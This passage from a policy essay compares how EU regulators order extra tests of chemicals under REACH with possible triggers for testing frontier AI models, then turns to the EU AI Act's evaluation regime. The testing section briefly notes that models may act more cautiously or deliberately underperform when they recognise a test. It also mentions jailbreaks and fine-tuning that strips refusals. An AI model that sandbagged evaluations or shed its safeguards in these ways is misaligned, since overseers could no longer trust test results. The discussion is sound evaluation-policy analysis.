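### Carbon tetrachloride: a request that failed

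ECHA lost a case in this way over carbon tetrachloride, which companies use in closed industrial processes under strict handling rules. In February 2014 ECHA asked all six registrants for an extended study of reproduction in animals. ECHA's *Announcement of appeal* lists Akzo Nobel, Dow and Solvay companies among those that challenged the request that May. The Board annulled the request in September 2015, in one of the rulings that established the three conditions.

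The registrants argued that the existing data showed harm to reproduction only at very high exposure. They said that only workers were exposed, and that they had little contact with the chemical. They also objected that the study would be expensive and use many animals, when ECHA may require tests on vertebrates only as a last resort.

According to Lexgo's *ECHA Board of Appeal ruling on substance evaluation process* (2015), a legal news report, the Board said that a potential risk must occur "in reality and not only theoretically", which resembles the "more-than-theoretical" standard that the American court accepted in 1988. The report gives the most detail on ECHA's failure to meet the third condition. The use of carbon tetrachloride was already subject to extensive controls, and ECHA could not show that they were inadequate. It had asserted a concern about reproduction without demonstrating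 that the study would improve how companies manage the chemical.

ECHA had also used the wrong procedure. The registrant with the highest tonnage had left out a study that the standard list required of it, and ECHA considered its reason for the omission inadequate. ECHA tried to make all six registrants pay for a new study instead of ordering that company to fill the gap after a compliance check. The Board found this disproportionate because it could impose significant costs on the smaller registrants.

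The Board's objection protects the way REACH divides the cost of testing. Companies that sell more have to supply more standard data, but all registrants share the cost of tests ordered under substance evaluation. If ECHA could use substance evaluation to fill ordinary gaps, a small producer would have to help pay for data that only its larger competitors owed. The Board has therefore held that the compliance check should normally come first. Lexgo's *ECHA Board of Appeal annuls ECHA's decision on substance evaluation* (2018) reports that in September 2018 the Board annulled another request, for a reproductive study in rats and a test of how a phenol compound behaves in soil.

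### Antimony: a request that survived

Campine, a Belgian company, lost a similar appeal on March 22, 2022. It was one of several companies that had registered antimony metal, used in solder and ammunition, at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. Germany had evaluated the metal in parallel with four antimony compounds. In March 2020 ECHA ordered a study in which rats would inhale antimony for 90 days. The laboratory would examine their lungs and hearts and trace the forms antimony took in their bodies.

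On the same day, ECHA ordered the registrants to supply missing mutation tests after a compliance check. According to the ECHA Board of Appeal's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2022), ECHA told them it ran both procedures at once because a gap in the standard data is enough to justify a compliance order, whereas substance evaluation requires a potential risk. The rat study was not on the standard list, so ECHA could not have obtained it through a compliance check.

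Campine accepted that antimony metal might harm the lungs and might cause cancer. It disputed the evidence about the heart, which was old and indirect. In a study from 1954, workers who breathed antimony at concentrations of 0.58 to 5.5 milligrams per cubic metre of air often had high blood pressure and abnormal heart traces. Other evidence came from small animal experiments and from patients injected with antimony drugs. ECHA also cited more recent research based on an American health survey.

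Campine objected that the early studies did not meet modern standards, and that injecting a drug produces far higher levels in the body than breathing dust at work. The Board accepted that the route of exposure could affect a study's weight, but said that such studies still counted as evidence of a potential hazard. It said old studies could also be sufficient, especially as Campine had produced none that contradicted them. The Board treated the company's expert opinion as a difference of view, not as proof of an error. The American judges in the EHA case reasoned similarly, treating the weakness of the animal studies as a reason for better ones.

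In its defence, Campine described the ventilation and breathing equipment that protected its workers, and the Board took this as confirmation that they might be exposed. Such controls don't matter under the first condition, which concerns only whether people may come into contact with the substance. Campine also acknowledged some potential exposure among consumers, for instance from ammunition, although it called this low.

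The controls could still have mattered under the third condition, as they had for carbon tetrachloride, but this time ECHA could name specific improvements. Some companies, but not all, had themselves classified antimony metal as a possible cause of lung damage after repeated exposure. The study's results might lead the EU to adopt a classification that bound every supplier, or a stricter one that would change the word on the label from "Warning" to "Danger". The study might also show harm to other organs and allow a more accurate safe exposure level, since the existing one relied on data from a related compound. The Board held that these changes would count as better risk management and that it did not need to examine the other controls already in place.

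The two rulings are hard to reconcile on this point. The request for carbon tetrachloride failed because extensive controls already existed, but the Board hardly considered existing controls for antimony once ECHA had identified a better label and a new exposure level. The outcomes may differ because the rules for antimony had more room for improvement. If so, the third condition is a serious obstacle for chemicals that the EU already regulates tightly and a modest one for others.

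Campine also argued, as a developer of any product might, that it was already working on its own step-by-step testing plan. It hoped the plan would show that data on one antimony compound could stand in for data on the others, which would spare some animals from testing. The Board replied that ECHA did not have to wait for a plan that was unfinished and might not succeed, because once ECHA had shown a potential risk, delay would undermine the protection of health.

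### How long it takes

The procedure and the appeals are slow. For triclosan, the final deadline for test results fell about six years after ECHA put the substance on its plan in 2012. ECHA originally wanted the results by September 2016, but BASF Grenzach's appeal automatically suspended the request. In December 2016 the Board dropped the part concerning effects on the heart and blood vessels and set a new deadline of December 2018. The company then asked the General Court to suspend the tests while it heard the case. The court's president refused because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The President of the General Court dismisses BASF Grenzach's application* (2017).

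Antimony metal took a similar time. It joined the plan in 2016, ECHA ordered the study in 2020, and the Board ruled in 2022. Until then the company did not have to produce any results, and the substance stayed on sale. The procedure builds in two delays. Member states have to agree on every request, which for triclosan took 18 months from the first draft to the final decision, and a company that appeals postpones its obligation to test.

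These cases were contested, which probably makes them slower than average, but companies appeal regularly. The ECHA article counts more than 120 decisions by the Board on all subjects between 2008 and 2020, and says that companies appeal against substance evaluation requests at a higher rate than against decisions about their registration files. It suggests this is because the law does not prescribe what ECHA may ask for, which leaves more to argue about, and because the results are more likely to lead to new restrictions.

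Carlos de Prada, who runs the Spanish campaign Hogar sin Tóxicos, says in El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026) that it takes more than ten years to get from first identifying a dangerous substance to a possible restriction. De Prada is a campaigner, but the dates of the triclosan and antimony cases make his figure believable, because they cover only the period before the authorities had the test results, and a restriction requires a separate procedure after that.

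### Restriction and authorisation

To restrict a chemical, a member state or ECHA must show more than a potential risk. Its dossier must show that the substance poses an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU. Two ECHA committees give opinions, one on the risk and one on the costs and benefits, and the Commission then drafts the restriction for a vote by the member states.

The restriction of PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals, has reached this last part of the process. National authorities proposed a near-total ban in 2023. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026). The committee supported a ban on the whole group, with exemptions for uses where a ban's costs to society would outweigh its benefits. The Commission should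 produce a draft within three months.

Even here, the authorities do not bear the whole burden of supplying evidence. The committee thought that some uses might need further exemptions but could not specify them, partly because it lacked data. A company that wants an exemption therefore has good reason to provide the missing information. The committee did not examine eight sectors in detail, including military applications and printing. It recommended a temporary exemption for these, so those uses would stay legal until someone has assessed them.

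Authorisation shifts the burden of proof to companies. ECHA first identifies substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or disrupt hormones. The Commission can then add them to a list of substances that nobody may use after a set date without permission. To keep using a listed substance, a company must apply for permission and show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

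The authorities still have to justify the first step, and companies contest it. According to the Court of Justice, the trade body PlasticsEurope challenged a 2017 ECHA decision on the entry for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, in the list of candidates for authorisation. The General Court dismissed the case in 2019, and PlasticsEurope appealed.

| Stage | Who carries the burden | What they must show | Default in the meantime |
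|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company | The standard data for its tonnage | Off the market |
| Compliance check | ECHA | A gap in the standard data | On the market |
| Substance evaluation | ECHA, relying on a national authority's work | A potential risk, a need to clarify it, and a realistic possibility of better risk management | On the market |
| Restriction | The authority that proposes it | An unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action | On the market |
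| Authorisation | The company that applies | Adequate control of the risk, or benefits that outweigh it and no suitable alternative | Off the market after a set date, unless the company applied in time |

Once a company has registered a substance, it can by default keep it on the market until a restriction or an authorisation date takes effect. During that time, the people exposed to the substance bear the risk of any unanswered safety questions. The duty to provide basic data reduces the number of these questions but does not change who bears the remaining risk.

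### The revision that did not happen

The Commission promised in 2020 to revise REACH and then postponed the proposal several times. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's assessments of planned laws, rejected a first version in September 2025. On April 27, 2026, Jessika Roswall, the commissioner for the environment, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose a revision. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), she thought it wrong to reopen REACH when companies needed legal certainty. The regulation remains fully in force.

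The Commission can still amend the annexes to REACH through a committee of member states, without the Parliament. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* describes the changes available by this route as minor. The National Law Review article is less sure, because earlier changes to the annexes of the EU's chemical labelling law had large effects. It does not expect a registration duty for polymers, but says the Commission could still ask for more data on substances sold in small amounts.

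The Commission could use this route to expand or cut the baseline data duty without a new law, because the standard lists of data are in the annexes. But the power to order extra tests is in the body of the regulation, and the three conditions come from decisions that interpret it. Those conditions are likely to stay the same unless the Board or the courts interpret the regulation differently.

El Español says the unsolved problems include out-of-date registration files, uneven enforcement between countries, and the failure to assess people's exposure to several chemicals at once. De Prada blames industry influence. The article cites an estimate by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that big chemical companies and their associations declare about €46.5 million a year in lobbying costs, some 60% more than in 2020. That spending shows the industry's interest in the rules, but not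 that lobbying caused the Commission's decision. The scrutiny board's rejection and pressure from member states, notably Germany, also played a part.

In November 2026 EU ministers approved a separate package to simplify the rules on chemical labels, cosmetics and fertilisers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The package does not change the conditions for ordering a test under REACH.

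The United Kingdom is considering a larger change to the balance between the two layers. After leaving the EU, it created its own version of REACH, under which companies would have had to register about 20,000 substances again. Industry objected to the cost of buying access to the European data. According to National Law Review's *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm* (2026), the government now proposes to reduce the hazard information that companies routinely submit but keep the requirements on use and exposure. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, would get targeted powers to request more when needed. It would follow EU decisions unless it had compelling reasons not to.

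The consultation on the legal text closed on November 10, 2026. If the plan goes ahead, the British regulator will hold less hazard data of its own when it decides which substances to examine further. It can manage with less partly because companies have already supplied the data in the EU. If nobody has registered a substance there, the regulator could face a problem closer to the EPA's.

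## What can count as grounds for concern about an AI model

The main possible grounds for requiring further tests of an AI model are the computing power used to train it, its scores on quick capability tests, its resemblance to a model already found dangerous, substantial modification after release, reported incidents, and warnings from staff or outside testers. Evidence can be harder to get than it is for chemicals. A chemicals regulator without a registration file can still look up a molecule's structure, its production volume and perhaps an old animal study, but an AI model's developer holds most of the equivalent information, and some of it does not exist until somebody runs a test.

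*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, compares possible grounds for concern by how early they can be measured, how hard they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. The measures available earliest generally provide the least information about danger.

| Signal | Who has it first | When it is available | Main weakness |
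|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer | Before training | Measures the effort put in, not the danger |
| Quick test scores | The developer, then anyone with access | After training | A low score may reflect a small test budget |
| Resemblance to a dangerous model | The developer, which knows how it built the model | Before or soon after release | Similar models can differ in the ability that matters |
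| Substantial modification | Whoever makes the change | At the time of the change | Most changes are harmless, and many go unseen |
| Reported incidents | The developer, users or victims | After something has gone wrong | Many incidents go unreported |
| Warnings | The tester or employee | Before release from staff, usually later from outsiders | Testers may lack access, and staff may fear for their jobs |

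### Training compute as a way round the circularity problem

Anderljung and colleagues ran into a circularity problem when they tried to define frontier models in 2023. They wanted the rules to cover models that could have dangerous capabilities, to tie regulation to public safety. But they acknowledged that a regulator would have to assess how likely a model was to have such capabilities before deciding whether the rules applied to it, and that nobody had a rigorous way to do this before training.

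A compute threshold avoids the problem because officials only have to count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI set one at 10²⁶. Developers plan this figure in advance to budget for training, so they and officials know early whether the rules apply, and officials need no evidence that the model could hurt anyone. In 2023, 10²⁶ FLOP cost roughly $100 million or more, so a company that could afford the training could probably afford to comply. A fixed number also prevents disputes like the one over the word "substantial" in the cumene case.

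A model's compute count is hard to check. The operator of a data centre may be able to verify it, but companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact compute they use, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). The count also depends on how it is estimated. *Thomson* (2026) describes models made by continued training, the larger of which took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP by its developers' estimate. They concluded that it fell outside the EU's stricter rules. They used chip utilisation rates measured during training, which made their estimate 2.2 times higher than if they had assumed a uniform rate of 30%. The difference did not matter for a model so far below the threshold, but it could for one close to it.

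The California working group saw a risk in letting companies decide whether a rule covers them. It cited an earlier AI policy in New York, where that discretion led to widespread "null compliance".

### How well compute predicts capability

Training compute predicts general ability fairly well among models built in the same way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score, C. It fitted the formula C = k log F + b, where F is the model's training compute, k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same amount to the score.

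The problem is that b keeps rising. It grew by about 0.3 a year among the best models, while k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. Based on these figures, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on four models per generation, and the range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

At the central rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with less than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU's threshold. Increasingly capable models can therefore fall below a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that a threshold could fall automatically under a formula based on new models' benchmark scores, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation.

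Training compute can also be a misleading guide to capability for models released within months of each other. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, attributes this to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let developers use roughly a tenth of the compute for that initial learning without losing performance. It also notes that some models trained with more compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform rivals.

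Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, further weakens the link between compute and capability. In *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), a distilled model with 8 billion parameters scored 86% on a mathematics competition test, slightly more than a 235-billion-parameter model that had taken nearly 60,000 times as much compute. That ratio seems to leave out the compute used for the larger model whose outputs trained the small one. Regulators would have to decide whether to count that compute. Epoch AI raises the same question about any model trained on data generated by a larger one.

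Training compute also excludes inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime bases duties on training compute, and none bases them on inference. It cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get frontier capabilities without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts on inference.

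All this evidence concerns general ability, which is only an indirect sign of danger. The single capability score predicts most benchmark results well, but models also specialise. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, have tended to be better at coding than their overall score predicts and worse at mathematics and at interpreting images. Small specialised models can be dangerous too. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. A threshold meant for general-purpose models would not cover that system.

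A fixed training-compute threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer unusual. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to exceed it. The projection weakens the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that thresholds impose a small burden because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models that deserve a test while covering less efficient ones that don't.

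Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would combine them with measures closer to the risk. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2023 paper, opposes the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

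The California working group recommended using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers who may deserve more scrutiny. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly treats compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", so a large training run can put a model in a stricter category, but a small one does not exempt it from scrutiny on other grounds. This approach seems right because high compute is weak evidence of danger but may be enough to justify a duty to report or a basic test, and low compute is no evidence of safety.

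### Scores on quick capability tests

A benchmark score more directly measures what worries officials, but nobody can obtain one until there is a model to test. Before release, usually only the developer has a copy. After release, outsiders can repeat the test if the developer gives them enough access.

A test result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to draw out the capability, known as elicitation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI data on cyber tasks for an overlapping set of models. They varied the token budget, which limits how many words or parts of words a model can process per attempt. They also summarised a model's earlier work when it ran out of room, and let models submit answers repeatedly. Each model tried each task five times under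 each set of conditions.

Increasing the token budget from a typical 64,000 to 5 million raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, rose by a similar amount when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million. The gains varied widely between models. The extra tokens added only 0.3 and 1.3 points on two software engineering benchmarks, whose usual budgets are already large, and made almost no difference on a medical benchmark.

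Scores on cyber tasks rose sharply when models could use more tokens. All ten models tested on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate what the models can do. Feedback also helped in some fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model answer repeatedly added 25 points if the software told it whether each answer was right, and 9 points if it did not. Unlike someone sitting an exam, an attacker often gets such feedback, because a break-in either works or fails.

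AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon for cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model completed the 32-step attack range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

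A small budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. The error also grows as models improve, because newer models get more out of additional compute. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An authority that relied on quick tests could underestimate both the latest model and how fast models were improving. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted many hours, so a quick test could have missed its success, even though a full test was cheap for an authority with access to the model and a suitable range.

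Not every study finds such large effects. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a substantially larger budget made almost no difference to one anonymised model on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending brought uneven gains on Cybench and no meaningful improvement on a defensive task. The differences may partly reflect the models' ages, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets. Testers can't assume that more effort will reveal more, so they have to check whether scores have stopped rising.

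Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), what a tester learns from a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability depends on how often the same method succeeds on models that have the capability, compared with how often it raises a false alarm on models that lack it. Two methods that succeed equally often on capable models can differ a hundredfold in how much evidence a failure provides. To estimate the success rate, testers need a positive control, meaning a model already known to have the capability, and no such control exists for a capability that no model has shown before.

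High scores can also mislead. A model may have seen the questions in training, which raises its score without making it more dangerous. A benchmark may also become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with the small budget, so the suite could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

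Some evidence suggests that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. They might act more cautiously than in ordinary use, or perform below their ability. Good behaviour and low scores are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they appear. This is less of a problem when a model successfully attacks a test network, because it must have the ability to do so.

### Resemblance to a model already found dangerous

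In the EHA case, the EPA inferred a possible danger partly from a similar molecule. European companies use the same kind of inference, called read-across, to argue that a new test is unnecessary. An authority could likewise demand tests of an AI model because a similar one had turned out to be dangerous. It could do so as soon as it knew how the new model was built, before anyone had tested it.

The analogy is weaker for AI, partly because it is unclear which similarities matter. A chemist can write down a molecule's structure exactly and compare it with another. Two AI models may have the same broad design and similar training compute, but one may have better data or a more efficient algorithm. Anderljung and colleagues raised this difficulty when discussing a rule that would exempt any model expected to perform worse than one already shown to be safe. The regulator would have to tell trivial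 differences from risky ones, using information that developers may regard as highly sensitive.

Closely related models can also differ sharply in the ability that matters. An official who inferred GPT-6 Astra's abilities from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have been wrong. Newer models can also be less capable in some areas, and AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

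A molecule stays the same after testing, but a model's capabilities can change when someone gives it new tools, a larger budget or further training.

Resemblance is more useful when one model is a modified copy of another, because their common origin is good reason to suspect common abilities. Rival models released at about the same time may also have similar capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the ten strongest models of late 2025 within about 0.2 capability units of each other, or four to five months' progress at the usual rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that any frontier capability is likely to become widely available in less than a year. If testers find a dangerous capability in one leading model, an authority therefore has some reason to look for it in the others.

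A model's resemblance to an earlier one is enough to justify a test if it makes danger plausible, since a mistake would only mean paying for an unneeded test. Resemblance could justify an exemption only if it ruled out danger, and the evidence from successive models does not show that it can.

### Substantial modification after release

Developers usually change a model after release, and other companies and individuals adapt it for their own purposes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls this second group downstream developers. They may fine-tune a model by training it further, or use scaffolding, which is software that helps it work through longer tasks. Both methods can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. For example, a downstream developer could override training that taught the model to refuse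 requests for help with chemical weapons.

Someone who modifies an AI model knows what they changed but may know too little about the original to foresee the effect. The original developer understands the model but cannot predict every modification, and may never learn of one if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A rule that recognised only changes involving a lot of compute would miss some that matter, such as fine-tuning that alters a model's values. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, the first stage of training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The developers of the Thomson models first made versions with altered values, one of which took only about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

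A rule could instead define a substantial modification as one that significantly raises a model's capabilities or weakens its safeguards. But then someone would have to test the modified model to find out whether the rule applied, so testing would again be needed to decide whether testing could be required. An authority could avoid this by listing the types of change that count, such as removing a model's refusals or connecting it to new tools. The authority would then need no evidence of harm, but the rule would cover many harmless changes, made by numerous and diverse downstream developers across the world.

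Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a developer could openly release a model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold, and someone else could then train it further and bring the total above the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Williams and colleagues also expect that rules for original developers will be necessary. They would consider direct duties on downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

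### Reported incidents

An incident report shows what happened when people used a model in the world, so officials do not have to guess the type of harm in advance. Users, victims, journalists and the developer may each have part of the information. But by the time an incident is reported, someone may already have been harmed. Reports of near misses can provide earlier warning.

The California working group expects many AI incidents to go unreported. Compliance is low even with some mandatory reporting systems in other fields, such as the one for reactions to vaccines. Companies may not notice an incident, or may have reason to keep quiet about it, and developers of open models often cannot see how people use them. The group recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and suggested legal protection or other incentives for those who report. American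 bills differ on how much reporting to require.

Reports are also hard to compare, because a popular model will probably feature in more incidents than an obscure one even if the popular model is safer. To adjust for this, officials would need to know how many people use each model and for what, which developers seldom publish. A broad definition of an incident can fill the system with trivial complaints, while a narrow one can miss new kinds of harm. The California group preferred to start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it after regular reviews. It also warned that agencies need staff to investigate reports, and cited an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years.

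A single well-documented incident may be a more useful trigger for testing than a trend. If a user shows that a model helped plan an attack on a hospital's computers, an authority has a specific question to test, even though the incident does not establish how easily others could do the same or whether the model made much difference. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence for deciding whether to test, particularly when the model is new or the harm is rare and catastrophic.

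### Warnings from outside testers and staff

Outside testers can look for problems before anyone is harmed. The California working group thought these testers had advantages over a developer's own team in scale, diversity and independence, since thousands of people can test a public model and many will try things its developer did not consider. But they usually start only after release. Outsiders who test earlier depend on the developer for access, and the value of their findings depends partly on how much time they had, who paid them and what they were free to publish.

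Some companies' terms of service also prohibit safety research, and researchers who find flaws may lose their accounts or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" to protect independent evaluation. Without such protection, an absence of warnings about a model may mean only that researchers were afraid to test it.

A developer's staff often know about a problem first, and they may be the only source of information about models that the company uses internally but has not released. But an employee may be wrong because they have seen only part of the evidence, and a disagreement about company strategy can look like a safety warning. An authority can therefore ask for documents or test results that support the claim before it orders new tests.

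Legal protection for staff may not cover the most useful warnings. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not break any law. The California group suggested that lawmakers consider covering a broader range of good-faith reports, and asked whether protection should extend to contractors.

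Even a credible warning about an unreleased model may be hard to verify without access to the model. Test records help if they show the token budget, the tools, and the number of attempts and failures. Without those details, a striking success could be one lucky attempt in a thousand.

### Dangerous capability or failed safeguards

Some of these signals suggest that a model is capable of harm, and others suggest that its safeguards have failed. Training compute, benchmark scores and resemblance mainly concern capability. Incidents, outside warnings and modifications may concern either. An authority needs to know which problem it suspects because the two require different tests.

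AISI obtained the Zero Energy results with the safeguards off, so they were evidence only of what the models could do. The next step would be to test the safeguards on the version that people can use. A jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, shows that a safeguard can fail, even if the model has no dangerous capabilities. The next step after a jailbreak would be a dangerous-capability evaluation with the safeguards off, to find out what they were blocking.

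A dangerous capability is much like a hazard, and safeguards limit people's exposure to it. The "see-saw" approach of chemicals regulators would therefore work for many AI models. A minor safeguard failure may justify a test if the model can attack a company's network, but the same failure in a much weaker model may not.

Safeguards are less reliable for models with published weights. Anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. Evidence that such a model has a dangerous capability should therefore count almost as much as evidence that its safeguards have already failed.

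A developer may block a jailbreak soon after hearing of it, so a test ordered because of it could come after the flaw is fixed. But jailbreaks often work on models from several developers, as the California working group noted. An authority that learns of one therefore has grounds to test other companies' models, even if the developer that first reported it has already blocked it.

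## The EU AI Act: from suspicion to a Commission evaluation

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets two layers of testing for the most capable general-purpose AI models, much as REACH does for chemicals. Developers must test these models whether or not anyone is worried about them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to demand access to a model and run its own tests. National authorities enforce the rules on most other AI products, but only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

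### Which models count, and how a developer can object

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

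*Article 52* of the act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the first condition or the developer learns that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject the argument if the developer cannot demonstrate this, so the burden of proof is on the developer. Since low test scores are weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer might have to do much of the testing it hoped to avoid.

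The Commission must justify designating a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria that include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. This lets the Commission designate efficient models that the compute threshold misses. After designation, the burden shifts to the developer, which can request a reassessment after six months but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision.

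### What developers must test without any trigger

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders. Systemic risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

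This baseline duty is looser than the one REACH imposes. Article 55 has no equivalent of REACH's standard list of tests, and a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. It is therefore harder for the AI Office than for ECHA to identify a gap in a company's file.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies much of the missing detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. A developer that follows the chapter must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. It must identify the systemic risks, test the model for them, judge the results against criteria it set in advance, and report to the AI Office. It must generally bring in independent outside testers, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified testers and found none.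 It must also run lighter tests during development at points it has chosen beforehand, for example when training reaches a certain amount of compute.

The process must start again ahead of a significant update, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains. More generally, the developer must revise its assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code gives several examples:

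- The model's abilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies build it into different kinds of product.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
- New findings or better test methods cast doubt on the earlier assessment.

If the developer is changing the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also send the AI Office an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

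These events also trigger testing, and they closely match the possible grounds for concern about an AI model. But the developer decides whether they have occurred, and it may not want to find out. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament objected that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

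The Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow it has to show the Commission that it complies with the act by other adequate means. Even if a developer signs and follows the Code, the Commission can still conclude that it has broken the law. Codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to the preamble of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 law that amended the act.

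### Who has to justify each step

Articles 89 to 94 apply when the AI Office wants more than the developer has supplied. The model stays on the market throughout unless the Commission restricts it.

| Step | Who must justify it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping classification above the compute threshold | The developer | That the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks |
| Designating another model | The Commission | That the model meets the criteria in the act's annex |
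| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
| Request for information | The Commission | That the information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | The Commission | That the information is insufficient, or that it is investigating systemic risk |
| Mitigation measures | The Commission | A serious and substantiated concern arising from an evaluation |
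| Fine | The Commission | An intentional or negligent breach |

### How a warning reaches the AI Office

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for two-year terms. Under Article 90, it may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" where it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk.

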